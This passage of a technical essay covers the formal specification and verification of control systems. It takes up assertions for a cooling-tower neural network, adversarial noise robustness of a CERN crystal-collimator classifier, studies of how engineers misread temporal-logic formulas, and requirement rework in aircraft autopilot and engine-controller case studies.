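NOT (max_mode = VENTILATION AND (speed < 0.6 OR speed > 1.0))
```

The engineer repeats the first line for each mode and the second for each range, and the highest range has to include 1.0. Defining VENTILATION once, next to the code that selects the mode, ensures that every assertion uses the same number for it.

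As stated in words, the monotonicity property compares two situations. If the network chooses ventilation now, it should still choose ventilation when everything is warmer. The printed assertion describes only one situation, requiring mode 2 whenever the three temperatures exceed 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1 °C. Whoever wrote the assertion may have found that the network selects ventilation at those temperatures and then checked whether it keeps doing so from there upwards. That would correctly check monotonicity from one starting point, but it covers only 38,640 of the 273,921 input combinations, or about 14%. Fernández Adiego's slides contain another version, in which the fan speed must not fall when the temperature rises.

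A PLC runs its program in repeated cycles, and the model checker can choose new temperatures for each. Two successive cycles can therefore provide the two evaluations that the property needs:

```
NOT (later_cycle AND prev_mode = VENTILATION
     AND in0 >= prev_in0 AND in1 >= prev_in1 AND in2 >= prev_in2
     AND max_mode != VENTILATION)
```

The variables beginning with `prev_` hold values from the previous cycle, and `later_cycle` is false in the first cycle, when there are no earlier values to compare with. The exhaustive test could check the same property with little computation. For each input where the network selects ventilation, the test only needs to check the three neighbours that are 0.1 °C warmer in one temperature, because any larger rise is a series of such steps.

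The robustness requirement refers to temperatures that change "slightly", but the assertion allows them to change by any amount between cycles. If the network can select two different modes, some pair of inputs must violate the assertion. The robustness counterexample therefore follows from the favourable result on reachable modes and adds no information. The first cycle is also a problem unless the program handles it separately, because the assertion compares the first selected mode with the variable's initial value.

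Adding a limit on the change is not enough, because a network that uses more than one mode still has to switch somewhere. The engineer also has to name a region in which a switch would be wrong, for example where the outlet water is above 24.5 °C:

```
NOT (later_cycle AND in_region AND prev_in_region
     AND ABS(in0 - prev_in0) < 0.15
     AND ABS(in1 - prev_in1) < 0.15
     AND ABS(in2 - prev_in2) < 0.15
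     AND max_mode != prev_mode)
```

The limit is 0.15 and not 0.1 because rounding can make a step of 0.1 °C look slightly larger than it is.

**Overflow that produces no negative number.** Softmax computes e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) from the raw scores a, b and c. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, e^a becomes too large to store once a exceeds about 88.7, and the computer normally stores "infinity" instead. Infinity divided by infinity gives a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value is less than zero comes out false, so the printed assertion accepts it. The one property for which the team found no counterexample may therefore not exclude the fault in its name. The repair is to state what a good score looks like:

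```
modes_nn[0] >= 0 AND modes_nn[0] <= 1
AND modes_nn[1] >= 0 AND modes_nn[1] <= 1
AND modes_nn[2] >= 0 AND modes_nn[2] <= 1
```

"Not a number" fails these comparisons too, and this time the failure makes the assertion false, so the model checker reports it.

Faults of this kind exist only in the program, not in the mathematical network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that existing techniques for verifying networks cannot certify that the software is free of faults. They propose verifying the floating-point code itself and built a set of benchmark programs for that purpose. PLCverif's slow approach has the same advantage because it starts from the program that will run on the plant.

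The program stores each temperature as a whole number of tenths of a degree and divides it by 10 to turn, for example, 236 into 23.6. In C, dividing one integer by another drops the remainder, so 236 would become 23. If the C code did this, the model checker checked only whole degrees, or 420 combinations of inputs instead of 273,921. Dividing by 10.0 keeps the decimal.

The VNN-LIB query in the slides limits the inputs to 20–25 °C, 23–27 °C and 8–21 °C but calls them only X_0, X_1 and X_2. The drawing of the network lists the wet-bulb temperature first and the outlet water temperature last. If the query followed that order, the outlet water would be colder than the wet-bulb temperature almost everywhere in these ranges, which a cooling tower cannot achieve. X_0 is therefore probably the outlet water temperature and X_2 the wet-bulb temperature. Comments naming each input in the query would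 have settled this.

### The temperature requirement is still missing

The controller is meant to keep the outlet water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. None of the six properties constrains the temperature that results from the network's commands. Temperatures appear only as inputs, and no plant model relates fan speed to water temperature.

A network that runs the fan at exactly 60% whenever it chooses ventilation would satisfy the corrected fan-speed limit, however warm the water became. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave closed-loop properties to future work. The study therefore compares tools on useful checks of a preliminary network, but does not prove that the cooling tower is safe.

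To verify the actual requirement, the control engineer would need a model of the water temperature in each mode and either a control envelope or a whole-loop analysis. The engineer would also have to justify the ranges. If X_2 is the wet-bulb temperature, the study does not cover values above 21 °C, when the tower has the most trouble cooling the water.

### A network that helps align a crystal

CERN's second case concerns tolerance of realistic noise, a common requirement for networks that read sensors. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) studied a network that assists human operators. It is not a controller, because its output goes to a person rather than a motor.

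Some particles stray from the beam of the Large Hadron Collider and form a halo around it. If these particles hit the superconducting magnets, they can heat the magnets enough to stop them superconducting. A crystal collimator uses a bent crystal to steer the halo into an absorber. This steering, called channeling, works only when the crystal is at almost exactly the right angle.

To find the angle, an operator slowly rotates the crystal while two monitors measure radiation. When channeling occurs, the losses near the crystal fall and the losses at the absorber rise sharply. The network classifies a sliding window of the two signals as channeling, no channeling, or "partial well", a weaker effect at the wrong angle. Collimation experts labelled the 1,689 examples used to develop the network.

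According to Fink and colleagues, a false report of channeling can make the operator stop too early and leave the crystal badly aligned, while a missed channeling peak wastes beam time on another scan. Operators usually align the crystal with a low-intensity beam, so the immediate danger is small. The study matters more for future machines, where CERN would like to automate the task.

### From "realistic noise" to a set of disturbances

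The property says that for a measured window x and every disturbance d in a permitted set,

class(x + d) = class(x).

The formula is simple, and nearly all the meaning lies in the permitted set. The team derived it from two physical causes. The electronics add small errors to each monitor independently. Fluctuations of the beam affect both monitors at once, because both respond to the same beam. The disturbance of monitor c at time t is therefore

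d_{t,c} = σ_c · (0.10·s_t + 0.02·n_{t,c}),

where s_t and n_{t,c} can take any value from −1 to 1, and σ_c is the standard deviation of that monitor's signal in the window. The shared term s_t is the same for both monitors. In total, a reading can move by up to 12% of the standard deviation.

The shared term matters because channeling moves the two signals in opposite directions, so a disturbance that pushes both the same way is harder to mistake for channeling than one that can push each signal independently.

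Fink and colleagues chose the limits 0.10 and 0.02 after analysing the noise in normal monitor data, and they call them a conservative upper bound. Such an analysis is a better basis than a round number from another paper. But the study doesn't report the underlying measurements, and normal data can't show how large the noise gets when a monitor is failing. An engineer who uses such a property in a safety argument should record who approved the limits, which data they came from and how often real noise exceeds them.

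Scaling the permitted noise by the standard deviation σ may make the limits conservative for some windows and too small for others. In a window with a high peak, σ is large, and so is the permitted noise. In a flat window, σ may already consist mostly of noise, and the property then covers an additional independent error of only one fiftieth of σ.

### Including the preprocessing

Before each window enters the network, a program subtracts the mean of each signal and divides by its standard deviation. It then adds zeros at the front until the window has 630 entries.

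Standard attack tools change the numbers that enter the network, which here can produce windows that no signal could cause. For example, normalization turns readings of 1, 2 and 3 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and its output always has a mean of zero. If a tool changes the last number to 1.32, the mean is no longer zero, so no readings could produce this input. A tool may also add noise to the zeros at the front, which don't come from a monitor.

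The team solved this by placing a wrapper in front of the network, made of ordinary mathematical operations:

1. It receives the values of s and n, each between −1 and 1.
2. It computes the disturbance and adds it to the recorded signals.
3. It normalizes the result and adds the zeros, as the deployed program does.
4. It passes the window to the unchanged network.

With the wrapper, an attack tool can search over s and n without any special handling of monitors or normalization, and whatever it finds corresponds to a possible signal. Building the scaling into the fan network's file served the same purpose. That scaling was one fixed subtraction and division, but this normalization depends on the window and involves a square root and a division by a changing number. Network verifiers need special methods for such operations, so Fink and colleagues used attacks and did not attempt a formal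 proof.

### What the attacks found

An attack starts from a window and repeatedly adjusts the noise in the direction that most weakens the network's answer, while keeping it within the permitted set. If the class changes, the property is false for that window, but a failed attack doesn't show that the property is true, because another search might succeed. The share of windows that survive the attack, called robust accuracy, is therefore an optimistic estimate.

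Of 296 test windows, 79.4% survived the attack from the software package Foolbox and 83.8% survived the one from ART, another package. Both attacks tested the same property, so the difference shows only that ART missed failures. At least 61 windows can change class under permitted noise.

The property compares the network's answer with its own earlier answer, not with the correct one, so a window that the network always misclassifies counts as robust. Without any noise, the network classified 93.9% of the test windows correctly.

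Leaving out parts of the translation changed the results a lot. When the ART attack could alter the zeros at the front, the measured robust accuracy was 71.6%, but it rose to 91.9% after the team discarded impossible inputs. In the crudest version, Foolbox attacked the normalized numbers directly and ignored the structure of the noise, and only 9.5% of windows appeared robust. Most of the failures disappeared when the team checked them against the deployed program, which raised the figure to 76.7%.

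That last figure is below the 79.4% from the careful attack, which seems odd. The final check tested the padding and the total size of the noise in each signal, but apparently not whether the noise had the required shared part, so some of the remaining "failures" may involve noise outside the permitted set.

The team then trained the network further on the disturbed windows that the attacks had found:

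| Shared and independent noise | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 10% and 2% | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 20% and 4% | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Accuracy without noise rose slightly, to 94.3%. The largest gain was 18.6 percentage points, at twice the noise level the team considers realistic. At the realistic level, the gain was 6.8 points. The size of the permitted noise matters more than the training, since doubling it roughly halves the original network's robust accuracy. Choosing smaller limits would therefore improve the result, so reviewers have good reason to ask where the limits came from.

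### From one window to a whole scan

Operators act on a curve of the network's answers as the crystal turns, not on a single window. One wrong point on the curve would probably not mislead them, but a long run of wrong points at the channeling peak could. The property for single windows is therefore stricter than necessary, because it forbids isolated errors, and also too weak, because it doesn't establish whether failures can occur together.

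Fink and colleagues extended the property to sequences. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their readings, so the noise on a shared reading must be the same in both. An attack must therefore be a single disturbance of the recorded signals that makes the network misclassify many successive windows. They also defined smooth sequences, in which the network's class probabilities change only a little from one window to the next, because operators would recognise wild jumps as an error.

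In a test on one scan, a single disturbance within the usual limits changed the outputs around windows 190 to 205 from "channeling" to "partial well", while the rest of the curve stayed much the same. An operator might have missed the correct angle as a result. This one example shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

The study doesn't formulate the requirement that operators would need, which would be something like "permitted noise never hides the peak for more than k windows in a row". Someone who knows the alignment procedure has to choose k; the formal-methods expert can't derive it from the network. Setting k to 0 would return the team to requiring that every window at the peak is robust.

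### When an expert would not call it a failure

A robustness check can also flag behavior that no expert would object to. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in networks that classify small images. The verifier α,β-CROWN looked for slightly altered images that a network classified differently from the originals. In one case, it altered a handwritten 0 that already resembled a 6, and the network then classified it as a 6. This violates the robustness property, although a person might also read the altered image as a 6.

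Checking thousands of images by hand would have taken too long, so the team replaced the expert with a vote among other networks. For the handwritten digits, they used nine networks and accepted any label that at least three chose. By this measure, 6.9% of violations were false alarms for the digits and 1.95% for a set of colour photographs. These headline figures match only the first column of each results table. Across all the tested networks and noise levels in those tables, the rates are 5.7% and 3.4%.

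The team also checked the first digits column by eye. Of the 48 violations that the vote had classed as false alarms, 13 were real errors, and of the 647 it had classed as errors, 44 were false alarms. The vote had therefore missed more than half of the 79 actual false alarms, which made up 11.4% of the 695 violations, although the figure in the paper is 12.86%.

Afzal and colleagues then changed the property but kept the same network. The network could now give any label that the vote had accepted for the original image, so it could label an ambiguous digit as either a 0 or a 6. The rate of false alarms among the new violations fell to 3.2%, and the verifier proved the property for 307 images instead of 294.

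The percentages apply to images and are of little use for controllers, but the method carries over. A collimation expert could look at the 61 windows that changed class and decide which lie on a genuine border between "partial well" and "channeling". For a controller near the border between two cooling modes, the expert has to ask instead whether both modes keep the water within its limits. Either mode may look reasonable there, but the property should allow both only if they do.

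## Where the engineers misunderstand one another

Fink and colleagues write that people from different fields commonly misunderstand one another when specifying a property, but they give no worked example. Such a misunderstanding is hard to notice in a meeting because everybody agrees with the sentence on the screen. People usually discover it only when somebody describes a particular run of the plant and asks whether the sentence allows it.

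### From the safety engineer to the control engineer

The sentences in this table are invented, but any of them could appear in a safety engineer's document about the cooling tower.

| Sentence | One reading | Another reading | Case where they differ | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tower must be safe." | The risk of injury is low enough to tolerate | No run ever enters a forbidden state | The water scalds somebody once in 100,000 years | How often may this happen, and whom does it hurt? |
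| "The fan control must not fail." | No part of it breaks | It never gives a wrong command | A network on working hardware commands 10% fan speed on a hot day | Does a wrong command count if nothing has broken? |
| "If the water reaches 55 °C, the compressor stops." | It must stop then, and may also stop at other times | It stops then and only then | An operator stops the compressor at 40 °C | May it also stop when the water is cooler? |
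| "The water stays around 30 °C." | Every reading lies in a narrow band | The average is close to 30 °C | The water swings between 20 °C and 40 °C | At what reading would you complain? |

IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safety engineer can call a plant safe even if it will injure somebody once in 100,000 years. A logician's "safety property" allows no exceptions, but it need not concern injuries. "The fan never runs above 80%" is a safety property even if its only purpose is to save electricity. "After overheating, the compressor eventually stops" is a safety requirement to the safety engineer, but logicians call it a liveness property because it requires something to happen eventually. An expert who sees the title "Safety requirements" and picks a tool for safety properties may find that the tool can't express the compressor requirement until somebody adds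 the 30-second deadline.

"Fault" and "failure" cause a similar confusion. In IEC 61508, a fault is an abnormal condition that may stop a part from doing its job, such as a relay contact that has welded shut. A failure is the event in which the part stops doing its job. Programmers often use "fault" for a mistake in the code. A badly trained network has a fault in the programmer's sense although no hardware has broken. A control engineer who thinks only of broken hardware will write a specification that covers lost sensor signals but not wrong commands from a network that is running normally.

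*How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) reports a survey in which working engineers disagreed about what "if" means. They showed no clear tendency to read the condition as merely sufficient or as also necessary. They also disagreed about timing, more for some sentences than others. For one of the sentences with the most agreement, 83 answers placed the consequence "eventually" after the condition, but only 56 of those also treated the condition as sufficient and not necessary.

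### From the control engineer to the formal-methods expert

Control engineers define many of their terms exactly, but formal-methods experts may have learned different exact definitions of the same words.

When a control engineer asks for a stable controller for a fan that cools water, they mean that the water temperature should return to its target after a disturbance. A neural-network expert may take "stable" to mean that the network's command to the fan changes little when the temperature reading changes little. A controller that always runs the fan at the same speed meets the second condition, even if the water temperature doesn't return to its target. It helps to ask whether the water temperature or the fan command has to stay steady.

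"The controller must be robust" has at least three readings. It can refer to disturbed inputs or to the margin by which a run satisfies an STL formula, but a control engineer often means that the loop still works when the plant differs from its model. If the fan belt slips, for example, a proof about disturbed readings still holds, but the water can overheat. The requirement therefore needs to state which changes the controller must tolerate.

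"After a change of load, the water settles at 30 °C" looks easy to formalize. Let *near* mean that the water is within 1 °C of 30 °C. The expert could write any of these:

- F near: the water is near 30 °C at least once.
- G F near: the water keeps coming back to 30 °C.
- F G near: from some moment on, the water stays near 30 °C.

Control engineers mean the last formula, with a deadline they call the settling time. If the water temperature swings between 26 °C and 34 °C forever, passing 30 °C slowly enough to be sampled near it, it satisfies the first two formulas and violates the last.

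On a run of fixed length, G F near and F G near are equivalent because both are true exactly when the water is near 30 °C at the final step. Water whose temperature keeps swinging could therefore pass a one-hour check if it happened to be near 30 °C at the end. The expert should ask how soon the water must settle, how close it must be, and whether it may leave the band again. With a sample every 15 seconds, the answer might be "near at every step from 40 to 240", which means from ten minutes to one hour after the change.

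"Until" is also ambiguous. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) contrast two readings of "x until y" in *Eventually, Understanding*. Both require x to hold until y becomes true, but the stronger one also requires x to become false at that moment. LTL uses the weaker reading, so the formula for "The fan runs at full speed until the water is below 28 °C" lets the fan continue at full speed after the water has cooled, which wastes energy.

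LTL's "until" operator also requires the second event to happen. On a day so hot that the water never gets below 28 °C, a fan that runs at full speed all day violates the formula, although most people would say it met the requirement as worded in English. Engineers can settle the intended meaning by asking what should happen if the water never gets that cool and whether the fan may stay at full speed once it does.

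Some sentences could describe either a state or a change of state. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to write formulas about coloured lights. They intended "Blue will turn on" to include a blue light that was already on, but some participants required the light to switch from off to on, which is just as reasonable. An alarm that has been stuck on since yesterday would satisfy "the alarm will turn on" under the first reading but not the second.

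In *Let's speak FRETish*, Mavridou asks two questions about similar sentences from an autopilot specification: whether the rule applies at every moment its conditions hold or only when they become true, and whether the response must come instantly or within a time limit.

### Three versions of an autopilot requirement

Lockheed Martin published ten challenge problems, each with a Simulink model and requirements in plain English. One is a conventional autopilot for a small propeller aircraft. Its requirement AP-003c concerns roll hold, a mode in which the autopilot keeps the aircraft banked at a fixed angle, called the reference. If the aircraft is banked by more than 30° when the mode engages, the reference must be 30° in the same direction.

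In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues needed three attempts to write this in the restricted English that FRET, a NASA tool, translates into temporal logic. A control engineer and a requirements expert worked on the wording together.

- Version 1: *if* the bank angle exceeds 30° and the signal "roll hold mode engagement" is true, the reference shall *immediately* be 30°. FRET treated the "if" as a trigger, so the rule applies only at the step where the whole condition becomes true.
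- Version 2: the reference shall *always* be 30° while the same condition holds. The rule now applies at every such step.
- Version 3: *when in* roll hold mode, the autopilot shall *immediately* set the reference to 30° if the bank angle exceeds 30°. The rule applies only at the first step after the mode switches on.

The team used FRET's simulator to find the difference between versions 1 and 2. They made the condition true for two steps in a row and the response correct only at the first step. Version 1 accepted the run and version 2 rejected it.

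A slightly longer run, with invented values, distinguishes all three versions. It assumes the engagement signal stays true while the mode is on. The last three columns give the reference each version requires.

| Step | Roll hold | Bank angle | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 20° | any | any | any |
| 1 | on | 20° | any | any | any |
| 2 | on | 35°, after a gust | 30° | 30° | any |
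| 3 | on | 35° | any | 30° | any |

The aircraft was banked at 20° when the mode engaged, so the autopilot should bring it back to 20° after the gust. Version 3 permits that. Versions 1 and 2 require the autopilot to hold the 30° bank caused by the gust, though version 1 stops requiring this one step later. Both would reject an autopilot that satisfies the English requirement.

All three versions are equivalent if the engagement signal is a pulse that is true only for the one step when the mode switches on. The word "engagement" can mean either the event of switching on or the state of being on, and the formula doesn't show which one the author meant, so the expert has to ask the control engineer how long the signal stays true.

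Another team had formalized the same sentence as "at every step, if the angle is above 30°, the reference is 30°". Mavridou and colleagues object that this omits the time of engagement. As they quote it, the formula also applies when roll hold is off, and it doesn't cover left banks, which have negative angles.

Version 3 matched the sentence, but the model checker Kind 2 found a counterexample. At the first step the aircraft was level and the mode was off. At the next step, 0.025 seconds later, the aircraft was banked 90° to the left, the mode was on and the reference was 0° instead of 30° to the left. The model had stored the bank angle from one step before engagement.

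The discrepancy also appears in physically possible flight, although a control engineer could easily dismiss this run because the aircraft would have to roll at 3,600° per second. Mavridou and colleagues wrote a fourth version of the requirement, which sets the reference to the previous bank angle if the aircraft is banked beyond 30° when the mode engages. Kind 2 proved that the model satisfies this version. So if the aircraft is flying steadily at a bank of 50° when the mode engages, the model sets the reference to 50°, while AP-003c requires 30°. The proof of version 4 describes what the model does and is no evidence that it meets the original requirement. The team believes the model is incomplete or wrong.

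Requirements that are clear on their own can also conflict with each other. In a second challenge problem, also a conventional autopilot, one requirement has the autopilot move from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. Another has it move from transition to normal operation when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. Both conditions can hold at once, but the autopilot can't enter two states, so someone has to ask which rule takes priority. The team gave priority to the pilot by adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second rule, and the checker then proved the revised rule.

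### From the formal-methods expert back to the others

Verification results have to make sense to the people who understand the plant, and "reachable" is the word most likely to mislead them. In one passage, Fink and colleagues define reachability as the output *always* lying in a given set. In their cooling-tower example, a fan-speed range is reachable if *some* input produces a speed within it. If a network's fan speed varies from 0% to 100%, the range from 60% to 80% is reachable in the second sense but not the first. Asking whether a claim holds for some input or for every input resolves the ambiguity.

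The "reachable set" that a tool computes can include states the plant never reaches. If it includes water at 61 °C, the safety engineer should ask to see a run that reaches that temperature.

"The property failed" can mean that the verifier found a counterexample or that it ran out of time. A safety engineer may take it to mean that equipment broke. The team can tell these cases apart by asking for a counterexample they can replay on the controller.

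Engineers can also misread percentages. Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control network produced unsafe accelerations for about 3% of its possible inputs. A safety engineer might misread this as a failure probability of 0.03, which would fall within SIL 1. A real car doesn't encounter all inputs equally often, so it could spend none of its time in that 3%, or most of it.

In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation at Bosch* (2023), automotive engineers at Bosch reported difficulty understanding formal notations, interpreting verification results and spotting inconsistencies between a requirement and its refinement.

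### How well people read and write formulas

Greenman and colleagues tested this for LTL. In 2020, 90 students in a logic course helped to generate the questions, and three later groups answered a selection of them. Each formula was short and was about simple things such as three coloured lights. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports tests of five more groups, three of which were also tested on a version of the logic for finite runs. The first three rows below come from the original study and the others from the follow-up.

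| Participants | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 22 computer-science students, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 computer-science students, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from a symposium on finite-run logic and their colleagues | 20% | 34% |
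| 31 embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The symposium participants were also short of time. But every group, including the experts, made more errors in writing than in reading.

Reading errors also add up across formulas. If a reviewer misreads 16% of formulas and the errors are independent, the reviewer has about a 17% chance of reading all ten formulas in a set of ten correctly.

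The most common writing error in the original study was leaving out "always", written G. For the compressor, the correct formula might be G (hot → F off), meaning that whenever the water is hot, the compressor is off then or later. Without the G, the formula requires this only if the water is hot at the first step. If the water starts at 30 °C, every run satisfies it, even one where the compressor runs until the hose bursts.

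Many people also misunderstood the "until" operator. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud overlooked that the second event has to happen. For "Red is on exactly once", fourteen people in the follow-up, some of them from the symposium, wrote a formula in which the red light comes on and then stays off forever, but forgot to rule out the light being on earlier.

A reviewer has to translate a formula correctly and also judge whether it excludes the hazard. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested something closer to this second task. Its 62 participants saw a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification for a robot's movements. They had to decide whether every movement plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, whether some might lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each participant judged 30 cases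 and got 45% right on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted specifications that allowed the robot to lose. In a safety review, this mistake is worse than rejecting a valid specification, because the reviewer approves a property that allows the hazard. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped checking once they had found one winning plan.

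Some cases showed the raw formula, some a decision tree and some an English text with the same content. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so symbols were not the main obstacle. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable or used it to make systems interpretable. None had tested interpretability on people other than the authors.

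In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the result by making people work through examples. Most of their 55 participants came from the general public. Two groups had to draw three winning runs before calling a specification valid, or one losing run before calling it invalid. In one of these groups, a program checked whether each run obeyed the specification. A control group only read the formula. Guessing between the two answers would be right 50% of the time.

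| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although drawing runs took almost twice as long. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs did not obey the specification. When a specification was faulty, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to find three good runs but missed the bad one. One participant instead imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to lose, which is much closer to how a safety engineer looks at a plant.

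### Whether training helps

Researchers made fewer errors than students in the original LTL study, so experience probably helps people write formulas. The benefit is less clear when people judge whether a specification does what it is meant to do. In the 2023 STL study, familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident, whether they were right or wrong, and to about the same degree. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity.

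Older experiments with Z, another specification language, support the same conclusion. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. A two-day course is therefore unlikely to make a control engineer a reliable reviewer of temporal formulas.

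### Whether the results apply to safety and control engineers

Few of the participants in the logic experiments did this kind of work. Three of the 29 researchers in the original LTL study worked in robotics. The embedded-systems students are the closest match to control engineers, and they had the highest error rates, but they were beginners working on homework. The follow-up warns that its results may not carry over to people learning in industry. The Bosch study and the survey on "if" involved practitioners, but the Bosch study covers what engineers find difficult, not how often they misread a formula.

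Real engineers have the advantage of knowing their plant and being able to run tools and ask colleagues, and they have more at stake than a small bonus payment. Safety engineers also look for ways things can go wrong as part of their job. Both STL studies suggest that people with this habit, for instance from auditing or quality assurance, might do better, but nobody tested this. However, the specifications in the 2023 study had only 17 to 49 symbols, and requirements for a real plant can be much longer.

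The experiments also don't cover a large part of the work on neural networks. The fan condition "at readings from 29.9 °C to 30.1 °C, the command is at least 0.625" contains no temporal operators, and control engineers read inequalities every day. With such a property, they are more likely to overlook a wrong unit, scaling or range than to misread the logic. The error rates for LTL and STL matter mainly for temporal properties of the whole loop and for the rules around the network, such as trips and mode changes.

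For those, asking the engineers about individual runs is safer than having them sign a formula. Deciding whether a run satisfies a formula was the easiest task in the follow-up for every group that took it. The computer-science students got 2% to 3% of these questions wrong, the symposium group 8%, and the embedded-systems students 20% to 27%. An engineer who only has to say whether a run of the plant is acceptable doesn't need to read the formula.

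*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) automates this idea. A program works out the intended formula from a teacher who labels runs and answers questions in plain language. The program found every target formula in its benchmarks with few questions, but it has not yet been tested with human teachers, who sometimes give wrong answers.

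## Why the specification goes round several times

When engineers settle a misunderstanding by discussing a particular run, they usually change the specification as a result. They also have to rewrite it when a term has no definition, when two requirements conflict, when a tool can't express a property, or when a counterexample reveals an assumption that nobody wrote down. The best-documented cases involve conventional controllers, but none of these causes depends on how the controller computes its commands.

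### Undefined terms in an engine controller

*FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes ten months of work on the requirements for a conventional aircraft-engine controller. The industrial partner, United Technologies Research Center in Ireland, supplied 14 requirements in English, 20 test cases and a Simulink model. Its engineers met the formal-methods team for an hour each month, and more often when needed.

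The first requirement begins "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied" and then gives examples of control objectives. The team first translated it almost word for word into FRET's restricted English, with one yes-or-no variable for each phrase. This version was grammatical, but it didn't define when "sensor faults" was true. The team then looked for the missing definitions in the test cases and asked the partner's engineers about the rest.

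| Phrase in the requirement | Meaning after the meetings | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| "control objectives" | Limits on settling time, overshoot (how far the thrust goes past its new value) and steady-state error (the difference that remains afterwards), and nothing else | Meetings |
| "under sensor faults" | One of the four sensors reads more than R above or below its nominal value, or gives no value | Test cases |
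| "while tracking pilot commands" | The pilot's input sets the thrust to V2 while the observed thrust is V1, and the thrust then has to reach V2 | Test cases and meetings |
| No phrase | The rule starts when a sensor value differs from its reference by more than E, and ends when the difference falls below e | Meetings |

"Tracking pilot commands" had a precise meaning that was lost during drafting. The phrase appears in seven of the 14 requirements, so a wrong guess about its meaning would have affected half the set. By the end, the team had added 28 "child" requirements that gave more detail, including one for each of the three control objectives in the first requirement.

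The partner checked the child requirements for errors and omissions, but some problems remain in the published text. In one test case, the sensor deviates by *at most* R% from its nominal value, while in the child requirement it deviates by *more than* R%. If R were 5%, the test case would cover a sensor that reads 3% too high, but the requirement would not. The requirement would cover a sensor that reads 40% too high, which is much harder for a controller to tolerate. Farrell and colleagues don't mention the difference, so it is unclear whether it was intentional.

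The condition for tracking also contains an "if": *if* there is pilot input, the thrust setting is V2. This if-statement is automatically true when there is no pilot input, so the tracking requirement, read literally, can also apply when the pilot does nothing.

Farrell and colleagues report that much of the detail came from the meetings rather than existing documents, and that they had at first misunderstood some of the text. Changes were slow because many child requirements repeat the same conditions, and the team often had to edit each copy by hand. The study ends when the requirements are ready for verification, so all of this rework happened before a tool had produced any counterexamples.

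### Conflicts and assumptions in a transport aircraft

In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015), Brat, Bushnell and colleagues verified parts of a conventional autopilot in a NASA simulation of a twin-engine airliner. The simulation had about 5,700 Simulink blocks and no written requirements. The team, which included an aerospace engineer, started from US aviation regulations and Boeing 737 training manuals and arrived at 20 properties.

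One of these, G-120, requires the autopilot to be able to climb at a defined rate, "to be limited by minimum and maximum engine performance and airspeeds". Suppose the pilot asks for 4,000 feet per minute and the engines can manage only 3,000. G-120 could mean that the aircraft must still climb, but more slowly, or that the requirement applies only to rates the engines can achieve, in which case the autopilot may ignore the command. After consulting the domain expert, the team chose the first reading.

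Two other properties contradicted each other. Under G-180, the mode that holds a flight-path angle engages whenever the pilot selects it and leaves the stick alone. Under G-210, this mode disengages if the pilot has also selected altitude control and the aircraft is within 200 feet of the commanded altitude. If the pilot selected both modes and left the stick alone 150 feet below that altitude, the flight-path mode would have to be on and off at once. The team resolved the conflict by refining G-180, but the code printed in the paper contains no exception for this case, so readers can't see what the team agreed.

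The word "climb" caused a bigger change. The team had no mathematical description of how the aircraft moves, so the model checker could not prove that it climbs. They therefore split G-120 into a part about the autopilot and an assumption about the aircraft:

- **To prove:** if the flight-path angle is below the commanded angle, the autopilot increases its pitch command.
- **To assume:** the aircraft then climbs faster.

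Domain experts confirmed the assumptions, but nobody verified them formally. The part the team proved is much weaker than the original English requirement. An autopilot that raised its pitch command by a millionth of a degree at each step would satisfy it, even though the aircraft would barely respond. The printed property also covers only commanded angles between 1 and 10 (presumably degrees) and leaves out engine performance. Anyone who relies on "G-120: proved" therefore needs to see the formula and the assumptions as well as the requirement.

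Deciding what to prove took much more effort than running the verification. Collecting the properties, formalizing them and working out the physical assumptions took 1.25 of about three person-months, while running the verification took 0.2.

### A verification service for a radiation-protection program

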